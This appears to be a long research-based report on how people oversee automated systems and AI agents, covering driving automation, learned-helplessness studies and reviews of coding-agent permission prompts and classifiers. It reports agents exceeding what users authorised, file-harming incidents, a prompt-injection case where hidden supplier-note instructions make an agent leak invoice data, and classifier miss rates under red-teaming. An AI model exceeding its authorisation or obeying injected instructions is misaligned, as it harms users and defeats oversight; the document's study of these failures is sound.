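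Tesla replaced an exact speed limit with a choice of gentler or more hurried driving styles, so drivers could no longer tell the car never to exceed, say, 65 miles per hour. Only drivers who wanted more speed kept a partial override, because they could press the accelerator to go faster for a while as the software kept steering. If even the slowest profile was too fast, drivers had to brake, which switched the software off and left them to do all the driving.

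There is a reasonable case for profiles, because a fixed maximum speed needs resetting whenever the speed limit changes and sticking to it may be hazardous in fast traffic. But the driver is still responsible for speeding. The driver may also know something the software may not know, such as that a particular bend is icy, and a profile is a clumsy way to pass that on. To show whether the change made driving more or less safe, researchers would need to compare similar trips with and without a maximum speed setting.

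### Taxis without a driver

A passenger in a Waymo driverless taxi can change the destination in the app, contact support, or press a button to request that the car pull over. The passenger can't steer, brake or choose a lane, and Waymo forbids touching the steering wheel. When the passenger requests a stop, the software determines where it is safe to stop.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared these taxis with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes involving suspected serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are rare enough that the 85 percent figure has a wide margin of error, but the difference is large.

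The study shows that a vehicle can be safe without giving the people inside a partial override. It doesn't show that removing passengers' controls caused the improvement, because it didn't include Waymo taxis that passengers could steer. Letting passengers steer might even do harm, since a passenger may be unlicensed, drunk or asleep, and would be grabbing the wheel without knowing what the car was about to do.

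The loss can still be unpleasant. CBS News reported in January 2025 that a Waymo in Arizona had driven a passenger in circles around a car park while he tried to get help from support by phone and worried about missing his flight. He could easily have driven out himself, but he had no way to give the car directions.

### When does the loss matter?

The main difference between the Waymo passenger and the MAX pilot is who has to deal with a failure. Waymo's software has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, and the company is responsible for making sure it can. Boeing counted on pilots to recover from a fault in MCAS. A company that relies on people as the safety backup has a much stronger reason to leave them the controls they need. Tesla's drivers are also the backup, so losing the ability to set a speed limit matters more to them than it would to a taxi passenger.

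Giving people responsibility for an automated system isn't enough if they lack the skill or time to override it. A pilot with ten seconds to act can't use an override that takes ten minutes to understand, and may choose the wrong mode while trying. Someone with practice and a few spare minutes can do more with the same override. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had enough time to use electric trim, but at the plane's speed the manual trim wheel was too stiff to turn in time.

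When automation rarely fails, people seldom need an override, but if Bainbridge is right, they will also be less ready to use it. Limiting the damage each failure can do is therefore a stronger remedy than making failures rarer, though the redesigned MCAS does both.

### How far this carries to AI agents

People who use AI agents are usually more like the pilot than the taxi passenger. They answer to their employer or customers for the result, and the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected show how often they have to correct the agents.

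Users of AI products generally have more time than pilots, whose aircraft keeps flying when they switch something off. A spreadsheet agent can stay stopped until its user is ready to deal with it. Re-prompting is slow, but the delay is rarely dangerous when the output is a document. Losing a partial override should matter more when an agent acts on live systems, such as a customer database or a stock exchange. Even then, the agent may act too fast for anyone to intervene, as in the nine-second deletion described earlier, and a limit set in advance would help more than an override.

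Skill varies more among users of AI agents than among airline pilots. An experienced programmer who can't edit one line loses a quick and reliable way to fix it, while someone who has never written code may gain little from the same control and could make things worse. The aviation evidence also comes mostly from trained people watching a process in real time, so it applies less to someone who reads a finished report at leisure.

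The switches are the most useful parallel to an agent's stop button. Stopping automation leaves its last effects in place, and when flight 302's crew stopped it, they lost their best means of reversing those effects. A stop button has the same weakness if it also closes the workspace or removes access to undo. Restarting can also be risky if nothing has corrected the instruction or data that caused the problem. A user might stop an agent, repair a file by hand and let it continue, only for the agent to make the same change again.

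## Do people stop trying to correct an AI that does not respond to them?

Users whose corrections keep failing may stop making them. Psychologists have studied this kind of giving up, called learned helplessness, since the 1960s. But there appears to be no published study in which researchers removed a control from an AI product and then measured how often people tried to correct the AI. The closest evidence comes from studies of animals, students and customer-service workers, and the results could have other explanations.

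### Three groups of dogs

In *Learned Helplessness* (1976), Maier and Seligman describe an experiment they published in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group could end electric shocks by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the yoked group received shocks of the same number, length and pattern as a dog in the escape group, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

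A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs from the escape group and the dogs without earlier shocks learned this readily. Six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

The escape group and the yoked group received identical shocks, so pain alone can't explain why only the yoked dogs gave up. Comparing shocked dogs with unshocked dogs would not have ruled out that explanation. Research on AI products has the same problem, because people who can't correct an agent usually also get worse work from it. They may give up because their corrections fail or because the agent is bad. To tell which, an experiment has to keep the quality of the output the same and change only whether corrections work.

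Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. A person's act R gives control over an outcome O if

P(O | R) ≠ P(O | not R)

Suppose an agent repairs a faulty formula 30 percent of the time, whether or not the user complains. The user has no control over the repair, even though a repair sometimes follows a complaint. If complaining raises the chance of a repair from 20 to 50 percent, the user has some control, although half of the complaints still fail.

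Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third later escaped normally. The rest did not, although they were physically able to jump and some crossed the barrier between shocks. In rats, the effect depended on how much work escaping took. Rats that had received inescapable shocks still pressed a bar once to end a new shock, but did badly when they had to press it three times. If people react similarly, a frustrated user might still click an undo button but give up on a correction that takes several steps.

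### Students and unsolvable problems

*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) used the same design with 96 university students. Some could stop a loud tone by pressing a button four times, while others heard the same tone but had a button that did nothing. In another version, students tried to work out which feature of a pattern was "correct", but the experimenter told some of them "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule, whatever they chose.

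Students who couldn't stop the tone were slower to learn how to stop a later one, and they generally did worse at anagrams too. Students given unsolvable problems were also worse at stopping a tone, but they did worse at anagrams only when the researchers repeated that part of the study with four problems instead of three.

The unsolvable problems resemble an unresponsive AI more closely than electric shocks do, because the students got feedback unrelated to their effort. But each group had only eight students, and all of them knew that both tasks belonged to one experiment. Hiroto and Seligman didn't know whether the effect would persist outside the laboratory. Students in every group also reported trying equally hard, so a survey asking AI users how hard they try might miss the effect.

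### What the 2016 revision changed

Maier and Seligman originally thought that the yoked animals had learned that their actions made no difference. In 2016 they reversed this account, arguing that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events and that animals instead learn that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, mostly from male rats. Prolonged shocks strongly activate serotonin cells in part of the brainstem, which makes the animals passive. If a rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats that could end the shocks still learned to do so, but later became as passive as rats that couldn't. Activating the same part protected rats that had no control from becoming passive.

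The passivity usually lasts only two or three days because, according to the revised account, the change in the serotonin cells wears off. The protective effect of control can last much longer. Young rats that had learned to end shocks were still protected against the effects of inescapable shocks 56 days later. Female rats learned to end the shocks just as well as males, but having control did not protect them. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way.

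If the revised theory applies to AI products, whether users keep trying to correct the AI may depend more on their past successes than on their failures. A programmer who has often corrected an agent successfully might keep trying after an update makes the agent less responsive, whereas a newcomer might give up sooner. This is a guess, because the theory concerns prolonged unpleasant events and a missing edit button is usually a minor annoyance. Users can also stop using the product, whereas the animals could not leave.

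Removing a control may also affect people differently from leaving in one that doesn't work. People can't learn that editing is useless from a product that never lets them try it. The yoked dogs' panel, which did nothing when pressed, is more like the broken regenerate button in ChatGPT and the coding agents that kept violating instructions after users complained.

### Upset customers at Alibaba

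A field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, shows how people respond when an AI agent hands them a conversation that has gone badly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an agent that handled some standard requests, while they answered all other requests themselves. They could take over from the agent at any time, and monitoring software also passed chats to them when a request was too hard for the agent or the customer seemed frustrated. The other 345 workers answered every chat themselves.

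With the agent, chats were about 3 percent shorter overall, and average customer ratings didn't change significantly. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale in the chats suited to the agent. The researchers then compared what workers did after taking over. The rating changes in the table are relative to similar chats that a person handled from the start.

| Reason for the handover | Chats | Change in rating | Messages the worker then sent | Chats where the worker was proactive |
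|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request too hard for the agent | 4,879 | None detected | 10.0 | 57.5% |
| Worker chose to step in | 1,362 | −0.52 | 9.9 | 56.6% |
| Software detected an upset customer | 954 | −0.93 | 8.9 | 44.4% |

When workers took over an upset customer's chat from the agent, they sent about one message fewer and were less likely to explain things or follow up without being asked. A language model that graded the chats also rated them as seeking less information and offering weaker solutions, but showing about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues call this consistent with learned helplessness, because the software detected the customer's frustration late and workers may by then have thought they had little chance of saving the chat.

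The study doesn't establish that explanation. Alibaba randomly assigned the agent to workers, but not upset customers to chats. Customers may have been upset because their problems were harder to solve, or may have given up on the chat themselves. They might also have supplied most of the necessary information before a late handover, leaving the worker fewer questions to ask. The workers' smaller share of all exchanges in these chats (43 percent, compared with 65 percent when the request was too hard) is weak evidence of low effort, because the agent had already taken up more of the conversation before the handover. The workers' number of exchanges was only slightly lower, at 5.1 against 5.5.

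Pay is another possible explanation. Workers earned money for each chat, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats the agent couldn't handle, so spending longer on an angry customer might have brought stress and no extra income. Workers may also have stepped in on the chats they expected to save, which would make early intervention look more effective than it is.

More importantly, the workers had full control after the handover, and the researchers didn't test whether earlier failures had made them try less. Ratings for the chats these workers handled alone rose by 0.09 points, and they switched away from those chats less often. One would expect worse service in those chats if helplessness had spread to the rest of their work, as it spread from tones to anagrams in the student experiments. The workers may have become discouraged about a particular kind of chat, but they hadn't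 stopped trying in general.

### Giving up after help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured giving up more directly. Its three experiments recruited 1,222 people and gave some of them an AI assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant had the solution to each problem, so people could get it just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to work on alone. They could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

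| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: earlier AI help / none | Skipped: earlier AI help / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test of skill beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second experiment gives the most reliable results on fractions. The first excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that threshold without any skill. As a result, it lost 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. The second experiment used a fairer method, and the difference in solving was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 5 percent for those who had asked for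 hints. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that asking for answers caused the skipping.

These results are about dependence on help, because the assistant had done what people asked. Until it was removed, they could ask for an answer or a hint, or not ask for help, and none of their corrections failed. Skipping a fraction problem is also different from leaving an AI's mistake uncorrected. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers made ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who did less of the work themselves had less chance to find out what they could do.

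Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people may do worse without AI simply because they are missing a useful resource, and not because using it has changed them. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing both groups without AI, so the people who had used it must have differed by then in practice, motivation or expectations. Some may just have been annoyed at losing it. In the two later experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only general tips or solutions they had already seen, which most people would miss much less than the AI.

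The study suggests that a very responsive AI could lead people to make fewer corrections, because those who get used to instant answers may have less patience for checking and repairing a flawed one. Testing this would require giving people AI output with mistakes, which these experiments didn't do.

### Three behaviours that look like helplessness

Someone who leaves an AI's error alone may have made a sensible decision. Correcting it is worthwhile if

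p × B > C

where p is the chance that the correction works, B is the benefit and C is the cost in time, effort and possible damage. People who were reluctant to re-prompt the simpler spreadsheet agent had a good reason, since it might have broken other parts of the sheet. If someone is making this calculation, they should correct more when the error matters more or the correction becomes cheaper.

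Helpless people underestimate the chance that their actions will work, and they keep underestimating it. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes a perceived lack of control that continues even though control might still be possible. A user who has spent months with an unresponsive agent may reasonably expect little from a new one, so initial reluctance doesn't show that the user is helpless. The user's behavior after a correction works is more informative. Someone who was only cautious should try again, but Maier and Seligman found that helpless animals and people often have difficulty learning that an action succeeded. For example, a rat might run across the box and escape the shock, yet still fail to do so reliably on later trials.

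People may also have lost the skill to correct the AI. They might overlook an error, or notice it and write a bad correction. This differs from helplessness because they still try. Instruction or practice on similar problems should help them. Someone who can fix an error but doesn't expect the fix to work instead needs evidence that it will. A researcher can test for lost skill by asking people to find and fix the same kind of error in a document that doesn't involve AI.

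Resignation to a company's terms is different again, because the user may still know how to correct a document and expect the correction to work if the product allowed it, but see no way to make the company bring back the edit button. That user would probably start editing as soon as the button returned, or move to a rival product that has one. The ChatGPT users who lost their version arrows don't look helpless, since they complained, contacted support and found workarounds. But users who had given up would be less likely to post in a forum, so we can't tell from the threads how many did.

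### The closest experiments so far

Two studies of people correcting an image-recognition system come close to the missing experiment. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 pictures in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around faces. Some could add and delete boxes and believed that the system would learn from this, while others only marked each result as right or wrong. The corrections did not affect later results, whose quality the researchers had fixed in advance. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it was improving.

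In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested the effect of correcting a system separately from the effect of believing that it was learning. They kept the system's accuracy at 80 percent and told only some of the 107 participants that it would use their feedback. Being told this made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy. Participants who corrected the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, perhaps because they remembered mistakes more easily after correcting them.

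Participants had to respond to every picture, so the study couldn't show whether people would stop correcting the system. They also didn't go on to use another system. Although the system ignored all feedback, participants who had been told it was learning rated their agreement that it used their feedback correctly at 4.7 out of 7 on average. This matters for any future test because people who don't notice that their corrections fail can't learn helplessness from the experience.

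### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct test could adapt the dogs' three groups to an AI spreadsheet agent. In the first stage, people would work in pairs without knowing it. When one person corrected a formula, the correction would appear in both spreadsheets at the same time. The partner could also type corrections, but the software would visibly undo them. Both would see the same drafts, errors and corrections, but only one could influence them.

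Partners have to know that the repairs came from elsewhere, or they might believe that their own edits had worked. Hiroto and Seligman used a red light to show students that the tone had stopped by itself. A notice such as "automatic revision" could serve the same purpose here. A third group would watch the same spreadsheets with no edit button. Comparing that group with the partners would show whether a control that doesn't work discourages people more than having no control.

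In the second stage, all participants would use a different-looking agent that responded properly to edits. The researchers would plant errors in its work, some needing one click to fix and others several steps. Participants would first mark the errors they saw, so that errors they missed wouldn't be counted as errors they chose not to correct. The main measure would be the share of marked errors that each person tried to correct. The researchers would also record whether people tried more often after a successful correction.

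If the partners tried less often than both other groups, that would be good evidence of learned helplessness. Testing spreadsheet skill beforehand would help rule out differences in ability. Randomly varying the payment for each repaired error would show how readily people responded to incentives. To find out whether the effect lasts and carries over, the researchers could present the second stage as a separate job several days later.

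Such an experiment might have to be large. It would need about 90 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the difference in skipping that Liu and colleagues found in reading, and nearly 1,600 for an effect as small as the one in their second fractions experiment.

AI companies could get a rougher answer from data they may already have. If OpenAI randomly removed the version arrows from some ChatGPT accounts and later restored them, it could check whether those users then edited fewer messages than users who had kept the arrows. Editing still worked without the arrows, so users might have edited less because they feared losing old replies, rather than out of helplessness. The same comparison would be more informative for a button that had stopped working and then started again.

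## Can someone who can only approve or refuse notice misbehaviour?

People who can only approve or refuse an agent's actions can notice misbehaviour, but they seldom do in a long run of routine permission prompts. In a large test by Anthropic, they stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In smaller experiments where bad actions came up often, people with the same two options stopped between 45 and 76 percent of them. Having only these options can also give users less reason to look for problems.

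### How much suspicion it takes to act

Acting on a suspicion is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that something is wrong, L is the loss if the agent carries on, and C is the cost of acting. A user should therefore act once p is greater than C/L. If a mistake would cost 60 minutes and aborting the task costs 30, the user needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If a check or a small edit costs 3 minutes, anything above 5 percent is enough.

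If ignoring a problem would lose a user 60 minutes, a user who is 20 percent sure there is one expects to lose 12 minutes by doing nothing. That justifies a 3-minute edit but not a 30-minute abort. If aborting is the only way to intervene, the sensible choice is to let the agent continue, even though the suspicion will be right one time in five. When it is right, anyone reading the log afterwards would probably conclude that the user hadn't noticed the problem.

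The value of a check depends on what the user can do with the result. Suppose a 3-minute check always finds any problem. If the user can then fix the problem with a 3-minute edit, checking is worthwhile when they think the chance of a problem is above about 5 percent. If the only remedy is to abort, which takes 30 minutes, that threshold rises to 10 percent. If aborting loses as much time as the mistake itself, checking gains nothing. Losing an edit control can therefore make people check less, even when the product still shows them everything.

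The difference between aborting and making a small edit matters less for severe mistakes. If a mistake would lose 3,000 minutes of work, aborting is worthwhile when the person thinks the chance of a mistake is above 1 percent, and a small edit is worthwhile above 0.1 percent. Most suspicions a person is aware of are probably stronger than either threshold.

People seem to weigh the stakes against the effort of checking. The 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they checked less when little was at stake or they were short of time. But some people end a task on slight suspicion. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs often ended the whole task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through all the terms and conditions. However,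 participants probably lose very little by ending a task in an experiment.

### What an edit tells the developer

Developers can also learn more from edits than from aborts. If a user changes "add up column D" to "add up column E", developers can see from the log which step went wrong, what the agent did and what the user wanted. If the user aborts, they can see only that the user stopped the agent. The agent may have made a mistake or been slow, or the user may have changed their mind.

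Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Pointing to the one wrong step in a twenty-step task supplies log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, if every step was equally likely to be wrong. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, and about 0.2 bits on average if users refuse 3 percent of the time. Correcting the step adds more information, although developers have to work out whether the correction fixes an error or reflects the user's taste.

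An approval prompt can also collect some of this information. In Anthropic's tools for building agents, a program can approve an action with changes, refuse it with a reason, or suggest an alternative. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's own prompt offers "yes", "yes, and don't ask again", a switch to automatic approval, "no", and a key for amending the request.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

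In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of them.

The 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve that many commands if 97 percent were safe and useful. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

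Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. In June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62 percent had either turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, a setting that gives users almost no prompts at which to notice a bad command.

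People approve quickly because of time pressure as well as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, but also skipping review because they were short of time. The paper warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust.

Approval prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both problems. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the command runs whatever the script contains, so reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal the danger.

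According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### One dangerous command among many

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

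Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate AI model, reviews actions instead of the user. People refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
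| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only 6. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people may also have learned from experience that the prompts were harmless. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from a run of identical results, the chance that the next prompt is harmful is 1/(n + 2) after n safe ones, or 14 percent after five and under 2 percent after fifty. If approving a harmful command loses 60 minutes and checking a prompt takes 3, a person who reasoned this way would stop checking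 after about 18 prompts, even without being tired. A break might help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who had concluded that the prompts were safe.

### How far the result applies

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command in a test environment threatened nothing they cared about, and L in the suspicion formula was close to zero for them. Developers with their own database at risk would have more reason to read the prompt and would probably do better, though nobody knows by how much.

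The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a system that blocked every command would score 100 percent and be useless. Auto mode's 89 percent is unlikely to come from blocking everything, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

The study shows that people in this setting were bad at reviewing frequent prompts. It doesn't show that people can't detect dangerous actions. It also doesn't show that participants would have noticed more with another control, because it did not compare people who could edit the commands with people who could only answer yes or no.

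Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans, thirteen times the rate for individual permission prompts. This gap may not be due only to the responses available to users, because plans and prompts differ in other ways. A plan usually covers a whole task and explains it in ordinary language, whereas a prompt may show one line of code. Users also have far fewer plans to read.

Many plan rejections are also probably requests for a revision rather than discoveries of misbehaviour. Anthropic's documentation labels the option "No, keep planning", and users can say what to change or rewrite the plan themselves in a text editor. A user might reject a safe plan because they want a different layout for a web page. The 39 percent shows that Claude Code users are willing to push back when they have something they can understand, but it doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

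### Reviewers who did better with the same two answers

In two experiments from 2026, people detected much more misbehaviour with yes-or-no prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

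One group of 34 people approved or refused each of the agent's actions. They stopped 59.6 percent of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. They may have noticed more unnecessary actions than they stopped, because some approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, an unnecessary step that many people might welcome. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68 percent of the unnecessary actions.

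Another 35 people could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, which is an intermediate control of the "before" kind. They stopped only 40 percent of the unnecessary actions. They mostly told the agent to ask each time, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions it asked about. Yan added people to this group after the original random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that more control before the work begins makes people better at noticing problems later.

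Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, let people only approve or refuse, but changed what they saw. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would violate the user's instructions.

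Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of them harmful. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
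| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even in the last version, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions.

In both experiments, people encountered a bad action every second or third prompt on average, in sessions of about 11 minutes in one and 20 in the other. Anthropic's testers encountered one per session. The short, frequent tests show what people can detect when they have good reason to look, while Anthropic's test is closer to daily work with a coding agent. The studies also used different people and tasks, so the gap between 13.6 percent and the higher figures can't be attributed to frequency alone.

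Reading more carefully may not be worth the time when bad actions are rare. If one action in a thousand were harmful and people caught the same share of them as in the table, reading the short prompts would save time only if each harmful action wasted more than about ten hours of work. For the fullest prompts, the figure would be about twelve hours, because people take twice as long over them. Neither estimate includes the time lost by refusing harmless actions. More detailed prompts make most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

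### When people can edit and test as well

More controls don't guarantee that people will notice an error. In their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work they could edit, test with their own examples and discuss with the agent. On two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks didn't detect. The programmers fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases.

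In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the supplied checks, but what they did often couldn't have exposed the mistake. In one task, the code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check the code, would not necessarily have revealed this. A programmer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero. Across all tasks, people produced evidence of the mistake in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30 of them.

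People rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the mistake remained. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task where the checks had failed. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so they are only weak evidence that the alertness fades. The study also had no group limited to approving or refusing, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without the editor.

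Research on other agents points to the same difficulty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Agents that worked from a plan took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to correct those that occurred didn't improve as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

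Clearer displays can even make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their answers weren't meaningfully more accurate. PISTA's users found slightly more issues than users of the simpler spreadsheet agent, but that difference was also unclear. The suspicion formula is a good reason to expect people to look harder when they can easily make corrections, but these experiments don't establish that they do.

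### Auto mode and what it misses

Anthropic first made auto mode a default on August 14, and later versions of Claude Code extended that default to every plan. Users and organisations can still choose manual approval.

The software first lets through actions that only read information, and most edits inside the project folder. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. In the version Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage flagged anything that looked risky, and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved.

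If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. Users can state a limit in the chat, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break it. Anthropic warns that this limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. It recommends a formal rule for any limit that must hold.

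Users can still interrupt Claude in auto mode, but they get fewer natural moments to do so. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users who want to steer have to decide when to look. When they do, the normal view no longer shows some of the signs it used to, such as the names of the files Claude reads.

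The March article also reports a test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17 percent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

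The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so at least some people working on their own projects noticed dangerous actions in time. Because of this selection, the 17 percent covers only problems that somebody eventually noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on problems that nobody noticed.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, helped find weaknesses, and the miss rate on its artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Those attacks were more malicious than Claude's normal mistakes, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the 17 percent.

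Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is useful because it comes from real use, but users chose their own mode. Anyone following Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the riskiest work, which could account for some of the difference.

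That advice is still to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. In March, the company wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who was carefully approving every action. The results from the 1,053 testers don't contradict this, since few of them appear to have reviewed carefully. The results also suggest that turning manual approval back on helps only if the user reads the prompts.

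### Thirty incidents that people noticed late

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, used public bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to reconstruct 30 incidents in which a problem got past both the software and the user. No report described someone noticing a problem before the action began. The person noticed during the action in 9 incidents, afterwards but before it had further effects in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16.

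Yan's selection criteria make the zero much less striking. A report had to describe an action or a change in the agent's controls that had real consequences. It also had to show either the agent apparently crossing a boundary the user relied on, or a failed attempt to stop it or recover. Someone who spots a dangerous command at the prompt and refuses it normally has no such incident to report, so the sample leaves out most cases where approval worked.

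It also favours well-documented cases. A broad search returned 1,161 reports, and a script ranked them by signs such as a consequential action or an attempt to recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports, along with 16 from an earlier search, and found 28 that qualified. One contained accounts from three people, making 30 incidents in total. A single researcher classified them all. The counts describe only these 30 incidents and can't show how often people notice problems in time.

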